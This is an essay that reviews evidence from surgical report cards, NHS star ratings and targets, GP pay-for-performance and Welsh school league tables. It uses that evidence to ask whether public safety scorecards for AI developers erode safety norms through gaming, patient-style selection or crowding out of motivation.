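Even with these caveats, the study is some evidence against the crowding-out argument. Publication doesn't seem to have made surgeons less careful about the outcome it measured. Many apparently treated the figures as useful information, as Frey and Jegen would expect when people find an intervention supportive. Kolstad describes a New York teaching hospital that already reviewed its cases thoroughly and knew its death rate. It learned from the state's figures that its patients were less ill than it had believed, which meant its death rate was worse than it had seemed, and it changed its practices. But Pennsylvania never stopped publishing during the study, so Kolstad can't show whether surgeons would have kept up their efforts without the report cards. He also measured only deaths in hospital, so he can't show whether other parts of their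 work suffered.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

Researchers describe three ways report cards might improve care, which Bevan and Hamblin (2009) call pathways in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. In the change pathway, doctors and managers want to do well, so they act once they learn of a problem. In the selection pathway, patients move to better hospitals, and other hospitals improve to keep theirs. In the reputation pathway, managers act because the public can see that their hospital did badly.

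Kolstad's results suggest that the selection pathway is weak, but they can't separate the other two, because every surgeon's figures became public. A Wisconsin experiment came closer, as reported in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003). In autumn 2001, an employers' cooperative published a report rating 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, with the best listed first. Copies went out with the Madison newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Nine months later, they surveyed managers about seven possible activities to improve obstetric care and four to improve heart care.

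| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric activities (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart care activities (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The last row is the most striking. Hospitals considered bleeding after birth a major cause of low obstetric scores. Hospitals with private reports had the same information about their own performance as publicly rated hospitals, but far fewer of them were doing anything about the bleeding. Managers of publicly rated hospitals thought the report would affect their hospitals' public image but not their share of patients.

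They also disliked it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the validity of the data at 2.1 on average, lower than either of the other groups did, and those with the worst scores trusted it least. The hospitals that most resented the report also did the most in response, which is another reason not to judge a scorecard's effects by what professionals say about it. Resentment might still turn into ritual compliance after several years, which a survey at nine months would be too early to detect.

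Hibbard and colleagues also asked managers which of 17 listed areas they had put most of their improvement work into. Managers in all three groups gave similar answers, most often pain control, physical restraints and preventing falls. By their own account, then, public ratings for obstetrics and heart care didn't displace their other priorities. This is some evidence against effort substitution, though a manager could give the same answer while spending less time on each area. Among managers who expected better scores next time, 15 percent thought the only reason would be a change in how staff coded cases, which hints at gaming.

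The follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), examined results as well as activity. Only one of eight publicly rated hospitals with poor obstetric scores still had a poor score two years later, compared with two thirds of the poor scorers that received private reports. But in an analysis that adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by similar amounts, and both groups improved more than hospitals with no report. The difference between public and private reports reappeared only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose score had fallen.

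The evidence that publicity prompts more activity is therefore better than the evidence that it improves care. The researchers also didn't choose the 24 publicly rated hospitals at random. These hospitals already dealt with the employers' cooperative, which may have made them more responsive to its report.

### New York and Scotland

New York has the best-known report card. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, risk-adjusted deaths after bypass surgery fell by 41 percent there between 1989 and 1992. Bevan and Hamblin cite an account by Mark Chassin, a former state health commissioner, who attributes the improvement to reputation. Patients didn't avoid hospitals with high death rates, and almost the only hospitals that used the data to improve were those the state had named as unusually bad. Mediocre hospitals mostly did nothing. If AI developers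 behave the same way, a company with a C may feel much less pressure to improve than a company with an F.

Besides putting hospitals' reputations at risk, New York sent inspectors to those with poor results and put some on probation until they agreed to make changes. The fall in deaths therefore doesn't show how much publication alone would have achieved.

Scotland's government took a gentler approach: from 1994, it published results for named hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, but insisted nobody should use the figures to make firm judgments about quality. Mannion and Goddard (2001), in *Impact of published clinical outcomes data*, interviewed 48 staff at eight trusts and found that the reports rarely led to better care. In six trusts, staff took some action on the stroke or breast cancer figures, but mainly to check whether the data were right. Most nurse managers and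 junior doctors knew little or nothing about the reports. Some trusts used the figures to support requests for money, and at one, satisfactory results gave the local health board a reason to refuse.

Bevan and Hamblin see the contrast with New York as evidence that report cards must threaten reputations to work. They may be right, but the Scottish reports had other weaknesses. Consultants distrusted the data, which were at least a year out of date and poorly adjusted for how ill patients were. Even a conscientious doctor who cared little about her reputation would have had good reason to ignore the reports.

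### How Kolstad and Hibbard can both be right

Kolstad concludes that if surgeons respond to information about their peers, publishing it matters less, and that more detailed clinical data might be more useful to them than a simplified public grade. Hibbard and colleagues conclude that publishing information has an effect beyond that of providing it privately. Both conclude that fear of losing patients was a minor motive. In Wisconsin, this may be partly because most doctors worked with only one hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too.

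The studies may have reached different conclusions about publicity because they covered different people. A surgeon's death rate reflects her own work, and she can often lower it herself. A hospital's obstetric score depends on dozens of people, and the chief executive may need outside pressure before he puts improving it ahead of all his other priorities.

Trust in the figures may also matter. Pennsylvania's report cards used clinical information beyond ordinary hospital discharge records, while Wisconsin's relied on a public database of hospital stays, and managers there complained about coding and unclear risk adjustment. People may need public scrutiny to act on figures they doubt, but not on those they believe. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) found a similar problem in eleven American communities where employers had created hospital report cards. Some report cards had little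 impact because employers and hospitals were in conflict, including over how to measure quality.

Shared data can also change practice without public shaming. Managed Care's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* describes a group of heart centres in northern New England that compared their results. Most doctors believed patients should stop taking aspirin weeks before surgery to avoid bleeding. The group found no sign of harm at hospitals that had ignored this advice, and its members now prescribe aspirin right up to the operation. Chassin thought such collaboration might be quite rare.

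A better test would give surgeons the same trusted figures but randomly assign whether nobody else, their colleagues or the public could also see them. If surgeons improved equally in all three groups, the information alone would be enough to explain the improvement. If they improved more when colleagues could see the figures, the response Kolstad calls intrinsic would be largely about professional standing. To test for crowding out, researchers would also have to stop the reports for some surgeons and see whether their results became worse than those of surgeons who had never received any.

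### Avoiding the sickest patients

Critics mainly object that surgical report cards lead surgeons to turn away patients who might worsen their reported results. Risk adjustment removes this incentive in principle, but a surgeon can see risk factors that the state's formula leaves out.

Suppose a surgeon has operated on 190 patients, with four deaths observed and four expected. Ten more patients need surgery. The formula gives each of them a 10 percent chance of dying, but she can tell it is closer to 20 percent. If she operates on all ten and two die, her ratio of observed to expected deaths rises from 4/4 = 1 to 6/5 = 1.2, although she has done nothing wrong. If she refuses, her ratio stays at 1, and any of the ten who die without surgery aren't counted.

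In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994. They used hospital spending in the year before admission as a rough measure of how ill patients already were. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can refuse to operate but hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive.

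| Average spending in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients in the two states with report cards changed much as it did elsewhere, but surgeons in those states were operating on healthier people. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year fared worst. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points compared with similar patients in other states, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but benefited only slightly.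 Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

They also found that the share of bypass patients who died within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. A researcher who looked only at those patients, as most earlier researchers had, would have judged the report cards a success.

How much surgeons avoided sick patients is still in dispute. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, but Kolstad points out that doctors who opposed report cards had a reason to say this. In his own data, surgeons who got the worst news from their report cards treated 12 to 26 percent fewer patients with diabetes or other recorded conditions that were left out of the formula. Those conditions had little effect on survival, and he calculates that avoiding such patients could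 explain at most about 5 percent of these surgeons' improvement.

Both findings could be correct. Kolstad acknowledges that, because he compared surgeons with one another, he would not have detected a change that affected all of them equally. His data also leave out patients who never had surgery, the group Dranove and colleagues were most worried about.

The two studies also differ on when Pennsylvania's report cards began to have an effect. Dranove and colleagues date it from 1993. Kolstad starts from May 1998, when the first widely available edition came out, because he believes few people saw the earlier ones. If he is right, Pennsylvania in the early 1990s is a poor test of whether report cards cause harm. But if the effect began in 1993, the surgeons in his "before" figures, from 1994 and 1995, were already responding to publication.

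Some of the shift was also beneficial. Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat more of the severely ill heart attack patients, and may be better equipped for them. The data end in 1994, before weaker surgeons had much time to improve or stop performing the operation. Surgeons probably avoided some very sick patients in the early years, and some of those patients probably suffered for it, but nobody has shown that the harm lasted.

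Admission records can't show whether such avoidance was crowding out, because a surgeon who refuses a patient to protect her figures may still care as much as before about the patients she accepts.

### What AI scorecards lack

Bevan and Hamblin draw on the Wisconsin research to list four features a performance report needs to affect behaviour. It must rank organisations, reach a wide audience, be easy for the public to understand, and be followed by later reports. The AI Safety Index largely has all four, so it could well prompt low-ranked companies to act.

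But nobody can count the disasters an AI developer has prevented, and serious incidents are too rare and too poorly reported to give a meaningful rate. Even a full count would need to be compared with an expected number, because a company whose agents work unsupervised on millions of computers will have more incidents than one that sells a translation tool, just as a surgeon who takes emergencies will have more deaths. Pennsylvania calculated expected deaths from records of tens of thousands of similar operations, and no comparable records exist for AI. Benchmark results can be counted, but they measure how a model answers test questions, not how much harm it does in use.

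Without such an outcome, an AI company can more easily dismiss its grade. Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models is in effect a complaint about missing risk adjustment. Surgeons could argue about which conditions the state had left out of its formula, but no formula exists that could settle Mistral's complaint.

Professionals also learn less about their own work from AI scorecards than from surgeons' report cards. The surgeons Kolstad studied improved when they learned something they couldn't have worked out alone. The AI Safety Index relies mostly on what companies have already published, so a safety engineer usually knows more about her company's testing than the reviewers do. She may learn how her company compares with its rivals, but the index doesn't score individuals, so she can't learn from it whether her own work is better or worse than she thought. In this respect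 she is more like a Wisconsin hospital manager than a Pennsylvania surgeon.

For an AI developer, the harmful equivalent of avoiding sick patients would be to avoid tests that might reveal a dangerous capability, or to leave the worst-behaved models out of the published results. Refusing to release a model for a dangerous use may protect the public, unlike a surgeon's refusal to treat a dying patient. Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not only those who have the operation. For AI developers, that would mean assessing the models they use internally as well as those they release.

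## Targets and star ratings in the English health service

Surgeons' report cards carried few formal penalties. But between 2001 and 2005, the government in England scored hospitals every year, published the scores and put managers' jobs at risk if the scores were bad. England is therefore a good place to test the argument's third premise, that scoring reduces safety overall.

### How the star ratings worked

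The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care through trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each trust received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hamblin explain that the rating depended on a few "key targets", mostly about waiting times, and on a longer list of lesser targets and indicators. There were about 50 measures in all. The ratings covered hospitals from 2001, ambulance services from 2002 and every type of trust from 2003.

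Missing one key target by a wide margin could reduce a trust's rating to zero stars. In 2004–05, for example, ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. A trust that reached between 65 and 74 percent got two penalty points, and one that reached less than 65 percent got six, which meant zero stars.

Three-star trusts won public praise and more freedom from central control. In the first year, the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004, *The Sun*, which sold more than three million copies, ran a two-page attack on the heads of the nine hospitals with no stars.

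Ordinary staff also felt the shame of a low rating. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with low ratings said they had more trouble recruiting. A bad grade might likewise discourage careful people from applying to an AI developer.

The ratings reflected a change in the government's view of what motivates public servants. Julian Le Grand, a British social policy scholar, distinguishes knights, who act for the good of others, from knaves, who act for themselves. British governments had long treated doctors and managers as knights, and often gave failing hospitals extra money. After a series of hospital scandals in the late 1990s, ministers in England stopped relying on this assumption, while those in Scotland and Wales largely kept it. Le Grand also warned that targets can turn knights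 into knaves, because they reward whoever produces the right numbers.

### Faster ambulances and altered records

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the 8-minute ambulance target for "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, but only England attached star ratings to it. Bevan and Hamblin's figures for about 31 English ambulance trusts show how much the ratings mattered.

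| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Trusts meeting it in 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it in 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target until the last year | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

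Trusts improved most on the standard that put their star ratings at greatest risk. The number of trusts that met the lesser target rose to 18 in 2001–02 and then fell to 7, although part of the fall came after the government dropped that target for half of the final year. This looks like effort substitution. It may also have been sensible, since people who might be dying should get an ambulance first.

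England as a whole met the 75 percent target from 2003. Wales missed it, received easier targets of 65 percent and then 60 percent, and missed those too. Scotland was also below 60 percent from 2004, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06. A shortage of money doesn't explain the Welsh results, because Wales spent more per person than rural English services that did better. Wales is the fairest comparison, since Scotland and Northern Ireland had set later deadlines.

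Waiting lists showed a similar contrast. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, plotted how many calls each trust had answered at each response time. The numbers should fall gradually as times get longer. At about a third of trusts, they dropped suddenly just after 8 minutes, because staff had changed slower times to 8 minutes or less. Analysts checked this by fitting a line to the number of calls answered in 7 to 8 minutes, using it to predict the number for the next minute, and comparing the prediction with each trust's records.

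The inspectorate estimated that altering recorded times had raised a trust's result by at most 6 percentage points. Reported results had risen by up to 20 points, so altered times can't account for all of the improvement. But the estimate doesn't cover every way of making results look better. Some trusts put fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in category A and others more than 50 percent, and trusts also differed on when to start the clock.

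The cheating was persistent. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. An audit later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership. That the practice continued under new managers suggests that the staff's norms had changed. However, the 8-minute target was also still in place, so the staff may simply have been responding to the same pressure as before.

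The health benefit is also uncertain. The government had predicted that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year, but the star ratings didn't measure survival. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restarted patients' hearts. If reported response times had improved but that figure hadn't, there would have been a reason to check the times.

### What a met target can hide

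In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) set out the conditions a system like this needs to work. They borrow a distinction between "dials", which can be taken at face value, and "tin openers", which only show that something may be wrong and should be investigated. Waiting times are fairly close to dials, while hospital death rates are tin openers, because a high rate may reflect poor care or very ill patients. Much of what hospitals do has no usable measure. Most indicators in the AI Safety Index, such as a company's whistleblowing record, are also tin openers.

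Even the star-rating indicators that seemed to measure performance directly were unreliable. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in hospital emergency departments, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said they had. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, though, and hospitals couldn't alter patients' answers, so some of the improvement was probably real.

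Bevan and Hood list four situations in which a government would see exactly the same result, a met target.

| What is happening | Example |
|---|---|
| Care is good, including the care nobody measures | An emergency department becomes faster and neglects nothing else |
| Measured care is good, but unmeasured care has suffered | A hospital sees new eye patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments |
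| The number is right, but the action defeats its purpose | A hospital keeps patients in ambulances outside until it is sure of seeing them within four hours |
| The trust missed the target and hid this | Staff change a response time of more than 8 minutes to less than 8 |

The star ratings covered only first appointments, so they missed serious harm at the eye hospital. Its clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years because of the delayed follow-ups, and the true number was probably higher.

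### Whether honest trusts learned to cheat

How often a met target is misleading depends on who is being measured. Bevan and Hood sort those being measured into four categories, extending Le Grand's two.

"Saints" care enough about public service to report their own failures. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor disguise them. Bevan and Hood's example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which did not try to conceal the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery unit. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but manipulate the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and some local services responded by refusing to book appointments more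 than 48 hours ahead. "Rational maniacs", such as Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they are doing.

Targets can work if most providers are saints or honest triers and remain so. Bevan and Hood argue that many won't, because honest providers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game the system. They compare this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good.

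The penalty points make it easy to calculate what a trust can lose by reporting accurately. Suppose two ambulance trusts each reach 62 percent of category A calls in time. The first reports 62 percent, gets six points and loses all its stars. Staff at the second alter enough records to add 6 percentage points, so it reports 68 percent, gets two points and, if it meets its other key targets, avoids a zero rating. The first trust's chief executive may lose her job, and her successor will know that she lost it because the trust reported its true figure.

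This is the closest existing theory of how scoring could erode a safety norm, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Some trusts are known to have gamed their targets. A spot check of 41 trusts in 2002 found that three (7 percent) had deliberately misreported waiting lists. Separately, about a third of ambulance trusts had altered response times. Bevan and Hood use these figures as a range for how common gaming was, but the figures come from different kinds of trust and different methods, so they can't show whether gaming was increasing.

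Nobody counted how many trusts were of each of the four types before the star ratings began, or tracked whether individual trusts changed type. Bevan and Hood call the claim that honest providers were in the majority to begin with "not-proven". They say the ratings seem to have increased the share of gamers, but this is an inference from the incentives and the cases that came to light. Some gaming began before the ratings. In 2001, the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. Four of the nine cases came to light because the trusts themselves identified them, which suggests that honest reporting had not disappeared.

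National Health Executive's *NHS performance management putting standards of care at risk* summarises a report by the health data company Dr Foster, which cites clear evidence of gaming in audits of waiting lists from 2003 and 2014. Gaming therefore still occurred after the star ratings ended, but two audits eleven years apart don't show that honest managers had started to cheat.

Reactive gamers, as Bevan and Hood define them, still share the government's goals, so an honest trier who becomes one may care about patients as much as ever. But the trust loses its norm of honest reporting, which can harm safety as much as a loss of concern for patients would, because nobody can act on a hazard that the records don't show. An AI developer could lose the same norm even if its engineers still cared about safety. If a published grade fell each time a company disclosed an incident, its rivals would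 learn to disclose less.

Bevan and Hood don't recommend abandoning targets. They suggest keeping providers uncertain about exactly what inspectors will check and when, auditing the data properly, and sending people to visit. Staff at the Bristol heart unit were distressed by what was happening there and might have told a visitor about problems that no statistical return would have revealed.

### The four-hour target and deaths

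The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from hospital emergency departments. From December 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 percent in 2010. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid about $300 in fines for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

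Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14 percent. The target applied to every hospital at once, so there was no untreated group for comparison. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that more than 10 percent of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline. The economists estimated the pattern of waits without that spike, then compared patients' actual treatment and survival with what that pattern implied.

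The working-paper version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), shows that the 14 percent refers to deaths within 30 days. Affected patients' risk of dying within a year was 8.7 percent instead of 9 percent, or about 3 percent lower. The percentage reduction is smaller after a year mainly because many more patients have died from all causes by then. The IFS, an economic research institute, calculates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

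Doctors also admitted about 12 percent more patients to hospital wards purely to meet the time limit, and many of these extra patients received little treatment there. This raised the average cost per affected patient by £95, or 5 percent. But the extra admissions don't seem to be why deaths fell. Deaths fell most among patients whose waits fell most, including people with sepsis or strokes, who need treatment quickly, and didn't fall among patients with various cancers. The fall in deaths also didn't depend on how full the wards were, although this strongly affected how many extra patients doctors could admit.

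The method is valid only if doctors didn't choose unusually healthy patients to hurry through. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found no difference. Hospitals may have falsified some departure times, but that would not have reduced the number of deaths, which came from official mortality statistics.

Many staff disliked the target. One medical student complained that colleagues identified patients by their time in the department instead of by name. The student may have been seeing a professional norm decline, but the same pressure was probably keeping patients alive. The measured gain looks large enough to outweigh a good deal of unmeasured loss. The target worked because delay itself was killing people, so hospitals that met it honestly were almost certain to do some good. Few AI safety indicators are linked so directly to harm. A longer safety framework,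 for example, protects people only if staff act on it.

### Mid Staffordshire

The worst case in the same period was Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands where many patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, led by the barrister Robert Francis, devoted a chapter of its 2013 report to culture. In *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, Francis (2013) said he had considered evidence from more than 250 witnesses and over a million pages of documents.

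HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health service finance staff, quotes his main conclusions. Francis mainly blamed the trust's board for failing to listen to patients, correct deficiencies and tackle an "insidious negative culture" that tolerated poor standards. He also found that doctors and nurses had withdrawn from managerial and leadership responsibilities. He said this failure resulted partly from a focus on national waiting-time targets and finances.

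The board had a strong reason to concentrate on these. In 2005 it decided to apply for foundation trust status, which required sound finances and good results on measures such as waiting times (Bidgood 2013, *NHS standards*). It could see exactly which numbers it had to reach, but it had no comparable prompt to check whether patients on the wards were suffering.

The prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that the Mid Staffordshire trust had pursued a narrow set of targets to the exclusion of patient safety, but he also said that Francis did not blame any specific policy (Parallel Parliament, *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)*, 2013). Targets may have made a bad board worse, or given it an excuse for ignoring complaints, but they can't be the whole explanation, because every hospital trust in England faced the national targets and most didn't fail in this way.

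The inquiry shows that a safety culture can collapse while managers pursue targets. It doesn't show whether the targets weakened the staff's norms or whether staff became discouraged because nobody acted on their concerns. Published data also had a benefit. National Health Executive notes that greater access to hospital data helped to expose the failings at Mid Staffordshire.

### Paying family doctors for quality

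Researchers lack a clear view of what happened to staff after the star ratings ended. They can learn more from a payment scheme for family doctors, because the government later withdrew parts of it. Family doctors in the UK mostly own small practices that contract with the NHS. From April 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid them according to more than 150 indicators, such as whether they had checked the feet of patients with diabetes. These payments at first made up 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income. The government dropped many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended the payments altogether in 2016.

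Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For 11 of these studies, they could compare recorded quality with the level that earlier trends predicted. The table gives the median change in percentage points.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
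| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Never paid for, measured from the start of the scheme | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The payments quickly improved quality, but after three years it was barely better than if the earlier trend had continued. When payments stopped, recorded quality fell sharply. Three years later, it was 46 points below the expected level for the most complicated tasks.

If payment had crowded out doctors' own motivation, one would expect performance to fall by more when payment ended than it had risen because of payment. In 14 groups of indicators for which Ho and colleagues had data on both, payment had added a median of 1.4 points after three years and its withdrawal took away 3.9. But the gain is measured from the level expected without payment, while the loss is measured from the level reached with it. Suppose 70 percent of patients received a check before the scheme, and the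 figure was already rising by 3 points a year. Without payment it would have reached 79 percent after three years, and with payment it reaches 80, so the gain is 1 point. The figure then stays at 80 until payment ends, and falls to 76. The loss is 4 points, but the share of patients receiving the check is still 6 points higher than before the scheme.

Much of the fall may also have been in record-keeping. Doctors had little reason to record some kinds of advice, such as advice about pregnancy for women with epilepsy, once nobody paid them to do so. Treatment indicators fell by only 2.8 points after three years. Prescriptions and vaccinations probably leave a record anyway, which would explain the smaller fall. Blood pressure control appeared to get worse, but the scheme counted patients with no recorded reading as uncontrolled.

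Ho and colleagues say that the payments may have reduced doctors' internal motivation to maintain quality, but none of their figures measures motivation, so this remains one possible explanation. The most direct evidence comes from interviews. Khan, Rudoler and colleagues (2020), in *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, reviewed studies of how practice staff experienced the scheme and describe moral controversy that created conflicts of interest for staff. Ho and colleagues report that in several interview studies, many staff thought they were giving less attention to work the scheme did not pay for and to patients' own concerns. Patients surveyed in another study reported slightly worse continuity of care.

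These accounts fit effort substitution at least as well as crowding out. A doctor who spends a ten-minute appointment completing the paid checks may regret having no time for the patient's own question, which is a sign that she still cares. Morale also fell for other reasons, including a steady decline in practice income after inflation. Some results suggest the opposite effect. Paying doctors to record risk factors or advise smokers in one group of patients was sometimes followed by more of the same work in groups that the payments didn't cover.

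*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) covers 36 general practices in Tower Hamlets, in east London, whose local funders let them replace the QOF, at no financial cost, with a scheme that encouraged more holistic care. Twenty-nine practices switched, and their results on the national indicators fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Those figures can't show whether patients gained more from the new approach than they lost, because the national indicators didn't measure what the new scheme was meant to improve.

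The wider benefits were mixed. By the third year, hospital admissions for conditions that good family medicine can prevent had fallen about 8 percent relative to other admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered fell no faster than in similar countries. Doctors also gamed some targets. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of year, and were often right at the payment threshold.

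### Hospital league tables since 2025

Twenty years after the last star ratings, the government began ranking England's hospitals again. NHS England, the body that runs the service, now sorts trusts into four segments, from 1 (best) to 4, and publishes new tables every quarter. The best trusts may gain more freedom, and The Week's *Hospital league tables* reports that leaders of low-ranked trusts face penalties.

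The ranking method can move a trust many places even when its average score barely changes. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* ranks trusts first by segment and then by their average score across all measures, where a lower score is better. In NHS England's *Acute trust league table Q1 2025/26*, the first of the new hospital tables, Queen Victoria Hospital had an average score of 1.70 but was in segment 3, and came 29th. In a 2026 edition, NHS England's *Acute trust league table*, it scored 1.58, was in segment 1 and came second. Moorfields Eye Hospital came fourth in the later table with a score of 1.7, the same as Queen Victoria's when it ranked 29th.

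NHS England also warns that the ranks are uncertain. One trust with very uneven results could belong anywhere from 3rd to 90th place. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found that hospitals' ranks for emergency waits, planned treatment and cancer diagnosis were not consistently related, so a patient can't learn much from a single rank about the department she needs. The rank may still frighten a chief executive, since the star ratings worked through reputation rather than patients' choices.

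NHS Providers, which represents trust leaders, says many of them support the principle of league tables but warns that badly designed tables can lead to shaming and closed organisational practices. People in a closed organisation stop sharing bad news, so the warning resembles Bevan and Hood's concern about honest reporting.

In November 2026, The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identified key flaws in the tables' design. According to a digest by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, also titled *Snakes and ladders* (2026), the analysis found five problems in the latest hospital results and concluded that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent to give a meaningful picture. The same month, the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judged that NHS performance had stabilised, but that the government was unlikely to achieve its goals because of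 competing demands.

This evidence doesn't show whether the league tables caused that stability or the missed goals. The government ranked every trust in England at once, so researchers have no unranked English hospitals to compare them with.

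## School league tables and inspection grades

Unlike England's hospital league tables, its school league tables have an unranked comparison group, because Wales stopped publishing its own school tables in 2001 while England continued. Welsh schools then fell behind English ones, at least in exam results. They should have gained on English schools if scoring does more harm than good, as the crowding-out argument's third premise implies.

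### Wales without league tables

From 1992, the government published tables of exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales. Newspapers turned them into rankings, usually by the share of pupils who got at least five GCSEs at grade C or better. Pupils take these exams at 16, and colleges and employers rely on the results. In July 2001, the new Welsh government, which had recently gained control of education policy, announced that it would stop publishing the tables because neither teachers nor the public supported them. The main change was that newspapers no longer had tables to print. Welsh pupils still sat the exams, inspectors still visited, and local authorities still discussed each school's results with its staff.

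Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used English schools to estimate what would have happened in Wales if the tables had continued. They matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 English ones that had similar past results, poverty and funding. They compared pupils who took GCSEs in the last two years before the announcement with pupils who took them between 2004 and 2008. Subtracting the English change from the Welsh change removes the effect of anything that raised results equally in both countries, such as easier exams.

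| | England, before | England, after | Wales, before | Wales, after | Welsh change minus English change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average GCSE points per pupil | 38.7 | 44.5 | 38.6 | 42.2 | −2.2 |
| Pupils with five good GCSEs | 46.4% | 54.7% | 49.8% | 54.6% | −3.5 percentage points |

After adjusting for pupils' earlier test results, poverty and school spending, Burgess and colleagues put the loss at 1.92 points per pupil. A point is one grade in one subject, so the loss is roughly the difference between a B and a D in one subject. Welsh results still rose after 2001, but more slowly than English ones.

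The loss was about 3.2 grades in the quarter of schools whose pupils had the weakest earlier results and about 2 grades in the middle half. In the top quarter, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Schools at the top of the tables generally had more applicants than places and a good local reputation, so they had less to fear from publication.

The loss was no larger where schools had more competitors nearby, so parents' choices don't seem to explain most of the effect. In a later summary, *Abolishing school league tables in Wales*, Burgess (2011) attributes part of the effect to parents' choices but suggests that "naming and shaming" may be as important, because it pressed low-scoring English schools to improve while similar Welsh schools could coast. Public shaming would fit the evidence from hospital star ratings, which worked mainly through reputation.

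### Other explanations for the Welsh results

There was no loss in 2004, but it was 2.1 grades in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008. New vocational qualifications that counted towards GCSE points may explain part of this pattern, but they cannot explain the whole 2006 gap. England introduced them in 2005 and Wales in 2007, which fits the rise and fall, but they supplied only 4.3 percent of a typical English pupil's points in 2006, or about 2 points.

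Harvey Goldstein and George Leckie, statisticians at the University of Bristol, compared the two countries' results on other tests as well as GCSEs, and argued that the gap might have little to do with league tables. Wales had also abolished most of its standardised tests for younger pupils, so English pupils may have done better at 16 because they had more practice at taking tests.

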